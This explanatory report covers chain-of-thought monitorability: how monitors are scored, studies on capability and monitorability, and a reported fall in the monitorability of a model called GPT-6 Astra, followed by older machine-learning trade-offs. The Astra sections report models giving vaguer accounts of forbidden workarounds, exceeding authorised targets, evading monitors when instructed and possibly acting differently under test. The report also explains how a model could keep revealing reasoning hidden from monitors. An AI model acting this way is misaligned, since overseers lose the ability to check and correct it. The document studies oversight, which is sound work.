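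Monitorability, the usual measure of how much a checker can learn, is how accurately the checker can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what it can see. If monitorability always fell as models improved, checkers that rely on written reasoning would face a trade-off between capability and oversight. The evidence in late 2025 was mostly reassuring, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported a large fall in monitorability in its newest model.

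### Text that the answer needs

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's chain of thought may be informative to a checker. The model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard task, and it may write them out on easier tasks even when it doesn't need to. Similarly, most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers but may mutter "seven eights are fifty-six" out of habit. Someone checking their arithmetic can rely only on the written working.

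Language models need text for long calculations because nearly all leading models are built on a design called the Transformer. A Transformer produces one token at a time, and for each token it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from a high layer can't return to a lower one unless the model writes them as text and reads them again. Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 steps that must happen in order, and a model has 100 layers that can each do at most one step. One pass covers at most 100 steps, so the model needs at least ten passes and must write at least nine tokens between them.

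This limit holds under stated conditions, mainly that the model has a fixed number of layers. It guarantees that the model writes something, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn language from human writing and tend to keep using words in their normal senses. But the text may leave out the harmful part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

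Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity for oversight fragile because developers could lose it in several ways:

- They could greatly increase reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and ignores readability, so that the text drifts away from ordinary English.
- They could train the chain of thought directly, for example to be short or inoffensive, which could make it a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions.
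- They could affect it indirectly by training the final answers to look good, because the same network writes both.
- They could adopt a new architecture that lets a model reason at length in numbers, without writing text.

Only a new architecture would change the limit. The other changes would affect how much a model writes beyond the minimum and whether people can follow it. Korbak and colleagues also warn of a loss that would come from capability: fewer tasks will need written steps as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally.

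### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan and colleagues. They built 13 evaluations, which cover 24 different environments and fall into three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to work out whether the hint influenced the answer.
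- Process evaluations use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats on 100 coding tasks and works honestly on another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheating cases and 10 of the honest ones, the monitor's true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags cases at random can expect at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which it gets by flagging half of them. A monitor that flags nothing scores 0, even if cheating is so rare that the monitor is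 right 99% of the time.

The score depends on the monitor as well as the model. When OpenAI tested several monitors on GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones generally did better, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on one test, which measures whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that a model is adjusting its judgement to please the user. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers.

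### More reasoning, more training and larger models

Developers can make a model more capable by letting it reason longer, training it with more reinforcement learning or making it larger. These methods affected monitorability differently in OpenAI's tests.

Models that wrote longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Longer reasoning also tends to improve answers, so capability and monitorability can rise together, although each answer takes more time and computing power.

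Reinforcement learning made little difference to monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little after that, even though there were reasons to expect a fall, such as limits on reasoning length that encourage a model to write less. But two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline if training grows much larger.

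To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of 100, then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks in maths, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models with the same average pass rate on three tests: GPQA-Diamond for science, AIME 2025 for competition maths and CodeForces for programming. At equal capability, small models that reasoned for a long time were generally easier to monitor than large ones that reasoned briefly. This may be because a larger network does more calculation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

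A company can therefore get a more monitorable system by running a smaller model for longer. The monitorability tax is what the company gives up to do this, and invented figures can illustrate it.

| Choice | Computing cost | Tasks solved | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, little reasoning | 1 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Small model, a lot of reasoning | 3 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Large model, more reasoning | 3 | 74% | 0.60 |

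A company that switches from the large model with brief reasoning to the small model with long reasoning solves as many tasks and raises the score by 0.20, but pays three times as much for computing. If it would have spent 3 units on computing anyway, its bill doesn't change, but it gives up the 4 percentage points of capability that the large model would have added. OpenAI describes the capability loss in its own tests as small, but doesn't count the longer wait for an answer.

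The tax shows that there was a frontier among these particular models. OpenAI trained each of them only once, so chance could have affected the comparison. The medium-sized model also fell well off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax could be larger or smaller on unfamiliar work.

OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, especially if the original reasoning was short. The follow-up answer alone helped less. A company could reserve this method for suspicious cases to avoid paying for extra reasoning on every task. These results are preliminary because OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question.

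### Studies that seem to disagree

A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes beforehand. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested for this dependence in 25 language models, using a puzzle in which every correct step is known. The model tracks the letters A, B, C and D in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each one.

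Suppose the correct arrangement after the first swap is B A C D, but Xin changes it to D A C B in the model's working. The next instruction is to swap boxes 2 and 3. A model that relies on the text continues with D C A B, while one that ignores it and works from the original puzzle gets B C A D.

| Model family | Followed the false step, smallest model | Followed the false step, largest model |
|---|---|---|
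| Qwen3 | 16–18% (0.6 billion parameters) | 97–100% (14 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 27% (1 billion) | 98% (12 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 7% (1 billion) | 73% (8 billion) |

Part of this rise is unsurprising, because a model that can't do the puzzle can't correctly continue from a false step either. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit. On these problems, the smallest Qwen3 models followed the false step 39% or 44% of the time, still far less often than the 14-billion-parameter models did. Across all 25 models, reliance on the text rose almost exactly in line with skill at the puzzle.

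Models that had to answer without writing any steps did no better than chance (about 4%, since there are 24 possible arrangements) on puzzles with four or more swaps. But on puzzles with only two swaps, the accuracy of the Qwen3 versions trained to follow instructions rose from 9% to 58% as model size increased. Larger models had started to solve the shortest puzzles internally, and Xin expects their reliance on short written chains of reasoning to fall eventually.

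Xin tested only one kind of puzzle, on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and turned off Qwen3's long-reasoning mode. Showing that a model relies on its written reasoning also doesn't show that the reasoning is complete, since a model could need every step it writes and still leave out a hint that influenced its answer.

MonitorBench, a 2026 set of tests by Han Wang and colleagues, measures disclosure. Xin reports that more capable models tend to be less monitorable on these tests, and that models were easier to monitor when the decisive information shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer.

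MonitorBench also calculates its score differently from OpenAI, as *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a model passes a test 20% of the time without a hint and 80% with one. At least 60 of every 80 passes with the hint, or 75%, must be due to the hint. If the monitor attributes 60% of the passes to the hint, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. MonitorBench's formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every pass to the hint would get the maximum score of 1, compared with 0 under OpenAI's formula.

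*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses OpenAI's formula and follows models through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. It reports only a weak relation between changes in monitorability and gains in capability.

| Study | What differs between the models | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Size and reasoning effort, at equal capability | A monitor's accuracy | Smaller models that reason longer are easier to monitor |
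| Xin | Size and skill at a puzzle | Whether the answer follows a false step | Reliance on the text rises with capability |
| MonitorBench | Capability | Whether a monitor detects what caused an answer | More capable models tend to be less monitorable |
| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* | Stage of reinforcement learning | A monitor's accuracy | Monitorability is only weakly related to capability |

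These findings can all be true. Xin suggests that a task's difficulty for the model doing it matters. A model that can solve a task internally doesn't need to write out its reasoning, so its text may leave things out, but it has to use the text for tasks too hard to solve that way. A fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, so monitorability can fall on those tests even if the hardest tasks each model can do still need just as much writing.

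Xin cites Richard J. Young's 2026 study of twelve reasoning models, which found that training method and model family were better predictors than model size of whether a model acknowledged a hint.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought was less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average score was lower at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. Sol also served as the monitor, which could have favoured Sol if models interpret text like their own more easily.

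Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also wrote nothing, or almost nothing, more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests, but not on two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that include a patient's opinion. In those two, a change in the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reason it wrote seemed unrelated to the change.

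Astra's wording was also sometimes vaguer. In an impossible coding task, it tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rule. OpenAI doesn't think this necessarily shows deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real, because on two tests Astra's answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. On some other tests, the difference came mainly from monitors misjudging Sol. Monitors that saw everything still did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths.

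The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. It gave models competition maths problems to solve this way and estimated the length of problem each could solve half the time.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Success at following instructions about its reasoning text, UK institute | 48% | 93% |
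| Success at following instructions about its reasoning text, OpenAI (chains of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The maths result is a more than eightfold increase, but the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, though people could generally understand it. The institute had little time and didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

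The other two rows measure how well a model can control its chain of thought, such as by writing it entirely in lowercase when asked. A model with more control could in principle hide more. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relation depended on the kind of instruction and evaluation. More control therefore doesn't by itself show how much monitorability a model has lost.

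When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI saw no sign that it could disguise reasoning that a task required.

#### Better behaviour that is harder to verify

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaves better than Sol. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct in a simulation of over 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes another test in which models face a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

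A monitor may raise fewer flags because a model commits fewer faults or because the monitor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose Sol commits 100 faults and the monitor catches 80% of them, raising 80 flags, while Astra gets 40 flags. If the monitor also catches 80% of Astra's faults, Astra committed 50. If it catches only 40%, Astra committed 100, as many as Sol. The actual drop in the detection rate on these tasks may be much smaller, but without knowing it, we can't tell how much of the fall in flags comes from fewer faults.

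*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, similarly objects that OpenAI relies on Astra's chain of thought for some of its main evidence of good alignment. This objection applies less to the fall from 48% to none if the test counts what the models did. That fall could still overstate the improvement if Astra behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

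#### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Other companies reported smaller or less clear changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares the companies' statements and proposes indicators that developers should publish. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but also described Argon's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. After adjusting for the length of the text, the company found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

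Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview under the instruction that worked best. In its tests, Anthropic also keeps finding reasoning that doesn't match what the model does, though Davies and Bearman say this is becoming less common in more powerful models. The three companies use different tests, so their results can't be ranked.

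### Capability or architecture

Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had changed Astra's architecture. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) describes the design as a "looped Transformer", also known as recurrent depth. The model passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. Looping can make a model cheaper to run, and Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

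Looping also reduces a model's need to write text, because the model can do more steps before each token. If the model with 100 layers runs 50 of them five times, one pass covers up to 50 + 250 = 300 steps. The 1,000-step calculation then takes four passes instead of ten, and the model has to write three tokens instead of nine. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, as Astra does.

Kahn reports the change as fact, but Davies and Bearman say that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture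 or to direct training of the chain of thought.

Greater capability could plausibly make written reasoning less informative, even without looping. More capable models can do more in a single pass, as Xin saw with two-swap puzzles, so they need to write less. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's concerns about their own models also suggest that Astra's architecture is not the whole explanation.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large for capability to explain all of it. It estimates that a model with Astra's general ability would solve maths problems of five to nine minutes without writing, well short of Astra's 30.9. It also notes that reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its reasoning in earlier OpenAI research, yet control has risen as OpenAI has done more reinforcement learning. Other possible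 causes include the looped layers and training data that now contains many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. These suspicions are reasonable, but contaminated test problems could explain some of the maths result, and a trend based on a few earlier models is weak evidence of what to expect from the next one.

Astra and Sol may differ in size, data, training and architecture, so comparing them can't separate the causes. Neither explanation amounts to a law. Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its reasoning than its predecessor did, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found little connection between monitorability and capability during training.

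Some architectural changes also do little harm to monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a version that refines many tokens together instead of writing them strictly one after another. The two models were similarly monitorable on OpenAI's evaluations, even though the new version wrote shorter chains of thought, which would normally make it harder to monitor. The comparison had no data for outcome-property evaluations, because the new model didn't misbehave on the only public test of that kind.

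The claim is most defensible for a fixed task. As models improve, they become more likely to manage that task without writing out their reasoning. If the institute's maths figures are right and apply to other work, Sol needed written reasoning for a ten-minute job and Astra doesn't, but Astra still needs it for a ten-hour job. Monitors would then stop seeing the reasoning behind short tasks first, and would still see at least some of it for long ones.

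That would be reassuring if serious harm always required long reasoning and that reasoning always revealed the intent. *Astra is hard to monitor* casts doubt on the second assumption. Someone plotting a revolution can benefit from a notebook that the police read, as long as she writes down only train times and egg prices. Similarly, a model might write down the innocent parts of a long plan and keep the revealing parts internal. This is possible whenever the revealing parts are short enough to work out without text, even if the whole plan is far too long for that.

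Astra's gap narrowed when it wrote more, so a company could probably recover part of the lost monitorability by paying for the extra computing needed to run it at higher reasoning effort. But Astra remained harder to monitor on destructive actions even with long reasoning. OpenAI is also studying monitors that read a model's internal activity, and training methods that encourage informative reasoning without teaching models to hide things. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

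## Earlier machine-learning trade-offs that were called inherent

Researchers disagree about whether Astra's lower monitorability comes from its capability or its design. Machine learning has had similar disputes before, and later work has tested the original claims in some of them. Three of these disputes are about whether accurate image classifiers must be easy to fool, whether a risk score can be fair in several ways at once, and whether models that people can understand must perform worse.

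### Accuracy and robustness

An image classifier can label a photo correctly and then mislabel it after somebody changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Its standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed within a fixed limit. The usual defence, adversarial training, is to train the classifier on attacked images, but this often lowers its standard accuracy.

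*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By one of its fitted formulas, the change to a photo needed to fool a classifier shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The formula gives zero at about 86% accuracy and impossible negative values above that, so it can't be a law for all classifiers.

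Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, offered a proof based on an invented task in which each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the class with probability p, for instance 0.95, and otherwise shows the opposite class. The many weak features are random numbers that average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but a classifier that pools 10,000 of them is right more than 99% of the time, even when each one's average is only 0.03 away from zero.

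An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn each average of +0.03 into −0.03, so that all the weak features point to the wrong class. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that against this attacker, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19%. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get only 1% of ordinary examples wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. Under attack, the two kinds of feature conflict in 95% of examples, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the ordinary ones, so it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of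 them, or 19% of attacked examples. In the other 5% of attacked examples, both kinds of feature are wrong, and a classifier that got those right would lose more accuracy elsewhere.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

Giving up four points of standard accuracy raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. More training data wouldn't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself. But for real images, Tsipras and colleagues said only that the trade-off "might be inevitable", and allowed that classifiers with perfect accuracy and robustness may exist for some standard datasets.

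#### Are real images like the invented task?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual limit on the attacker | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
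|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In every case, the classes are more than twice the attacker's limit apart. If an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, the image is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is right. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this well separated. Their theorem doesn't contradict the one by Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes overlap in the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented.

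The proof is weak in practice because its classifier requires every possible image of each class. Real classifiers learn from a sample, and the ones Yang and colleagues trained performed much worse. The table compares ordinary training with TRADES, a method that makes a classifier's output change more slowly around each training image. Robust accuracy is measured against one standard attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: standard / robust | TRADES: standard / robust |
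|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% / 86.0% | 99.6% / 98.7% |
| SVHN | 96.7% / 1.5% | 94.1% / 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% / 0.0% | 84.7% / 52.3% |

Making classifiers robust did not reduce standard accuracy on handwritten digits, but it reduced it by 9 points on CIFAR-10, where the classifier still failed on nearly half of the attacked images. Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods, because classifiers that were almost perfect on their training images did much worse on new ones. They then added dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, this raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the version without dropout had not reached the best achievable combination of the two.

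Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off "is not inherent" goes a little further than their evidence. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), a robust classifier can exist even if no one can learn it from data. The paper's "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns tasks where a perfectly robust classifier always exists and ordinary accuracy is easy to learn. Real images might be like this too, in which case the trade-off would persist even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

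In more recent theory, too, the direction of the relation between accuracy and robustness depends on the model. According to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), higher accuracy can lower a model's accuracy under noise if the model isn't robust to begin with. Suppose noise flips 70% of a model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones on a yes-or-no test. A model that is normally 90% accurate then gets 34% right, while one that is normally 60% accurate gets 46%. Higher accuracy wouldn't have this effect in a more robust model.

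The bound proved in Tsipras and colleagues' paper still holds for the kind of data they describe. The broader claim that image classifiers must give up accuracy to become robust deserves the weakest of the four grades, a pattern seen in one generation of methods. The result on handwritten digits is already an exception to that broader claim.

### Fairness between groups

COMPAS is a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and given the data, one could hardly have been true without the other.

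Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with a formula that links four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk one. They are related by

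false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 500 | 200 |
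| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

If a predictor has the same precision and miss rate in two groups, and correctly flags at least one person in each, its false positive rates can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates or there are no false positives. This holds for a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge who relies on instinct, because we can fill in the whole table by counting, without knowing how the labels came about. In the data Chouldechova used, from Broward County in Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

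*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. A score can meet three conditions at once only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too.

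Their proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, x = 1 − y in the first group and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) in the second. If y is 0.6 in both groups, x is 0.4 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both groups can have the same x and the same y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

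This limit has also outlasted several technologies. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, point out that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already proved that several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests can't all be met at once. They also prove that if two groups' data differ, a model that passes any finite list of fairness checks must fail some other check, so passing the list can't certify that the model is fair. This holds even if the base rates are equal, although the largest possible failure shrinks as the list gets longer, provided the list contains the best checks.

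#### How much a tolerance helps

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which matters because few people need the rates to be exactly equal. If all three conditions hold to within 1%, then either the base rates differ by no more than about 10.5 percentage points or the score is close to perfect. The base rates in the Broward County data differ by 12 points, so only a nearly perfect score could meet all three conditions at that tolerance. At a tolerance of 5%, the limit on the gap rises to about 32 points, so the theorem no longer rules out a less accurate fair score for those defendants, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

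In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues examined what is possible when fairness measures can differ slightly between groups. When they allowed differences of up to 5 points in precision, miss rate and false positive rate, they found many acceptable combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. They also searched five real datasets for lists of people that met the fairness conditions and in which 70% of the people were correct choices.

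| Outcome and groups | Base rates | List sizes for which a fair list exists |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam, rural / urban students | 39.9% / 28.1% | 5–90% of the students |
| Ukrainian exam, female / male students | 4.3% / 10.7% | None |
| German exam, rural / urban students | 27.0% / 8.6% | None |
| Diabetes, female / male patients | 90.1% / 44.8% | 5–10% of the patients |

Whether a fair list exists depends on more than the gap between the base rates. A 6-point gap on the Ukrainian exam left no fair list, while a 45-point gap for diabetes left a few. Bell and colleagues found fair lists more often when the base rates were near 50%. Their search used the actual outcomes, so it shows that a fair list exists but not that a model could find it in advance. The same problem weakened the case for perfectly robust image classifiers, since such a classifier could exist without being learnable.

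Whether a tolerance helps also depends on how we measure unfairness. If precision in the invented groups rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the false positive rates fall from 20% and 5% to about 4.2% and 1.1%. The difference shrinks from 15 percentage points to about 3, which many people would accept. But one rate is still four times the other, and that ratio stays the same at any precision below 1 as long as both groups have the same precision and the same miss rate. At the Broward County base rates, the ratio would be about 1.6. ProPublica's complaint was about a ratio, so a more accurate score wouldn't have resolved it.

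People can also change the theorem's conditions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that keeps the scores calibrated but requires equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions based on them. It also describes a model in which people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to the prediction rule, so base rates are not fixed.

The fairness result is a theorem, the strongest grade, and it applies to real groups whenever their base rates differ and the predictor makes false positive errors. But it only proves a conflict between definitions of fairness. It doesn't show how much a fairness rule reduces accuracy, which varies. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) defines fairness as giving both groups the same distribution of predictions. In its simulations, removing almost half of the gap between the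 groups added only about a quarter as much error as removing all of it.

### Accuracy and interpretability

A model is interpretable if people can follow how it reaches its answers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is often a myth, although many people assume that the most accurate models must be "black boxes", which nobody can follow. She argued that in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, designers should build interpretable models from the start instead of adding explanations to black boxes afterwards.

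An interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind, but it can match it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that black boxes are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and says that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model. If most people don't try, the shortage of accurate interpretable models is weak evidence of a trade-off. But that doesn't show that an equally accurate interpretable model exists for every task, and language models are a much harder case than a risk score with a few inputs.

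#### A measured frontier

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured the trade-off in small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A transformer's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect each other. In an ordinary, "dense" model, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each part connects to many others. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to be exactly zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models.

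The researchers measured capability by how well a model predicted the next piece of code. They measured interpretability on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, then counted the remaining connections. Fewer connections mean a smaller "circuit" for people to understand. The sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

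The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One part detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. The model did fail on such lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Overseers would like to be able to predict faults in this way, before seeing them occur.

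Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights held fixed, making a model sparser made it more interpretable but less capable. But increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, so larger models had a better trade-off between the two.

Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think "fundamental constraints" will probably stop this kind of model from ever matching the efficiency of dense ones. But they also see considerable room to improve training methods and software, so the present factor of 100 to 1,000 isn't fixed.

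They tried to avoid this trade-off by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of opening quotation mark and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with the other type. If this worked for large models, people could study the sparse model to understand the dense one that customers use, without reducing the dense model's performance. So far the results are preliminary and cover only two simple tasks.

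Gao and colleagues acknowledge that small circuits aren't the same as understanding. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether a single weight has a role that people can explain. It compared two sparse models, one of the coding models and one trained on simple stories, with two dense models, one of them also trained on simple stories. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. The evidence that sparsity helps therefore doesn't depend only on counting connections, although all of these models are small.

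Nobody has derived the trade-off between capability and interpretability, so it also gets the weakest grade. Gao and colleagues found it in the models they trained, and it shifted when they made the models larger. They also raise the possibility that very capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If that is true, part of the trade-off would be permanent, but experiments on small models doing simple tasks, such as closing quotation marks, can't show whether it is true.

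### Why only the fairness result stayed a law

A proven trade-off is a law in practice only if the theorem's conditions hold in the cases people care about. Two groups often have different base rates, which anyone can check by counting, and improving the predictor doesn't change those rates. The robustness theorem that Tsipras and colleagues proved also covers every classifier, but it requires classes that overlap once an attacker has made small changes, and the four image datasets don't meet that condition.

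The fairness result, the only one of the three trade-offs that is a law, is also a poor model for the claim that capability weakens oversight. Kleinberg and colleagues' conflict disappears when prediction becomes perfect, and it gets milder as precision rises, when measured by the difference between false positive rates.

We can't estimate from three cases how often a supposedly inherent trade-off turns out to be temporary. These three are famous partly because people argued about them, and it would be easy to overlook trade-offs that everyone accepted or that a better method removed without much notice. The two cases with weaker verdicts also still involve losses in performance. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' best robust classifiers still lost accuracy, and no sparse model comes close to the leading language models.

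Comparisons of chain-of-thought monitorability between models look more like the 2018 robustness measurements than the fairness theorem, because they don't include a condition that anyone could check before building the next model.

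## How to test whether a trade-off is a law

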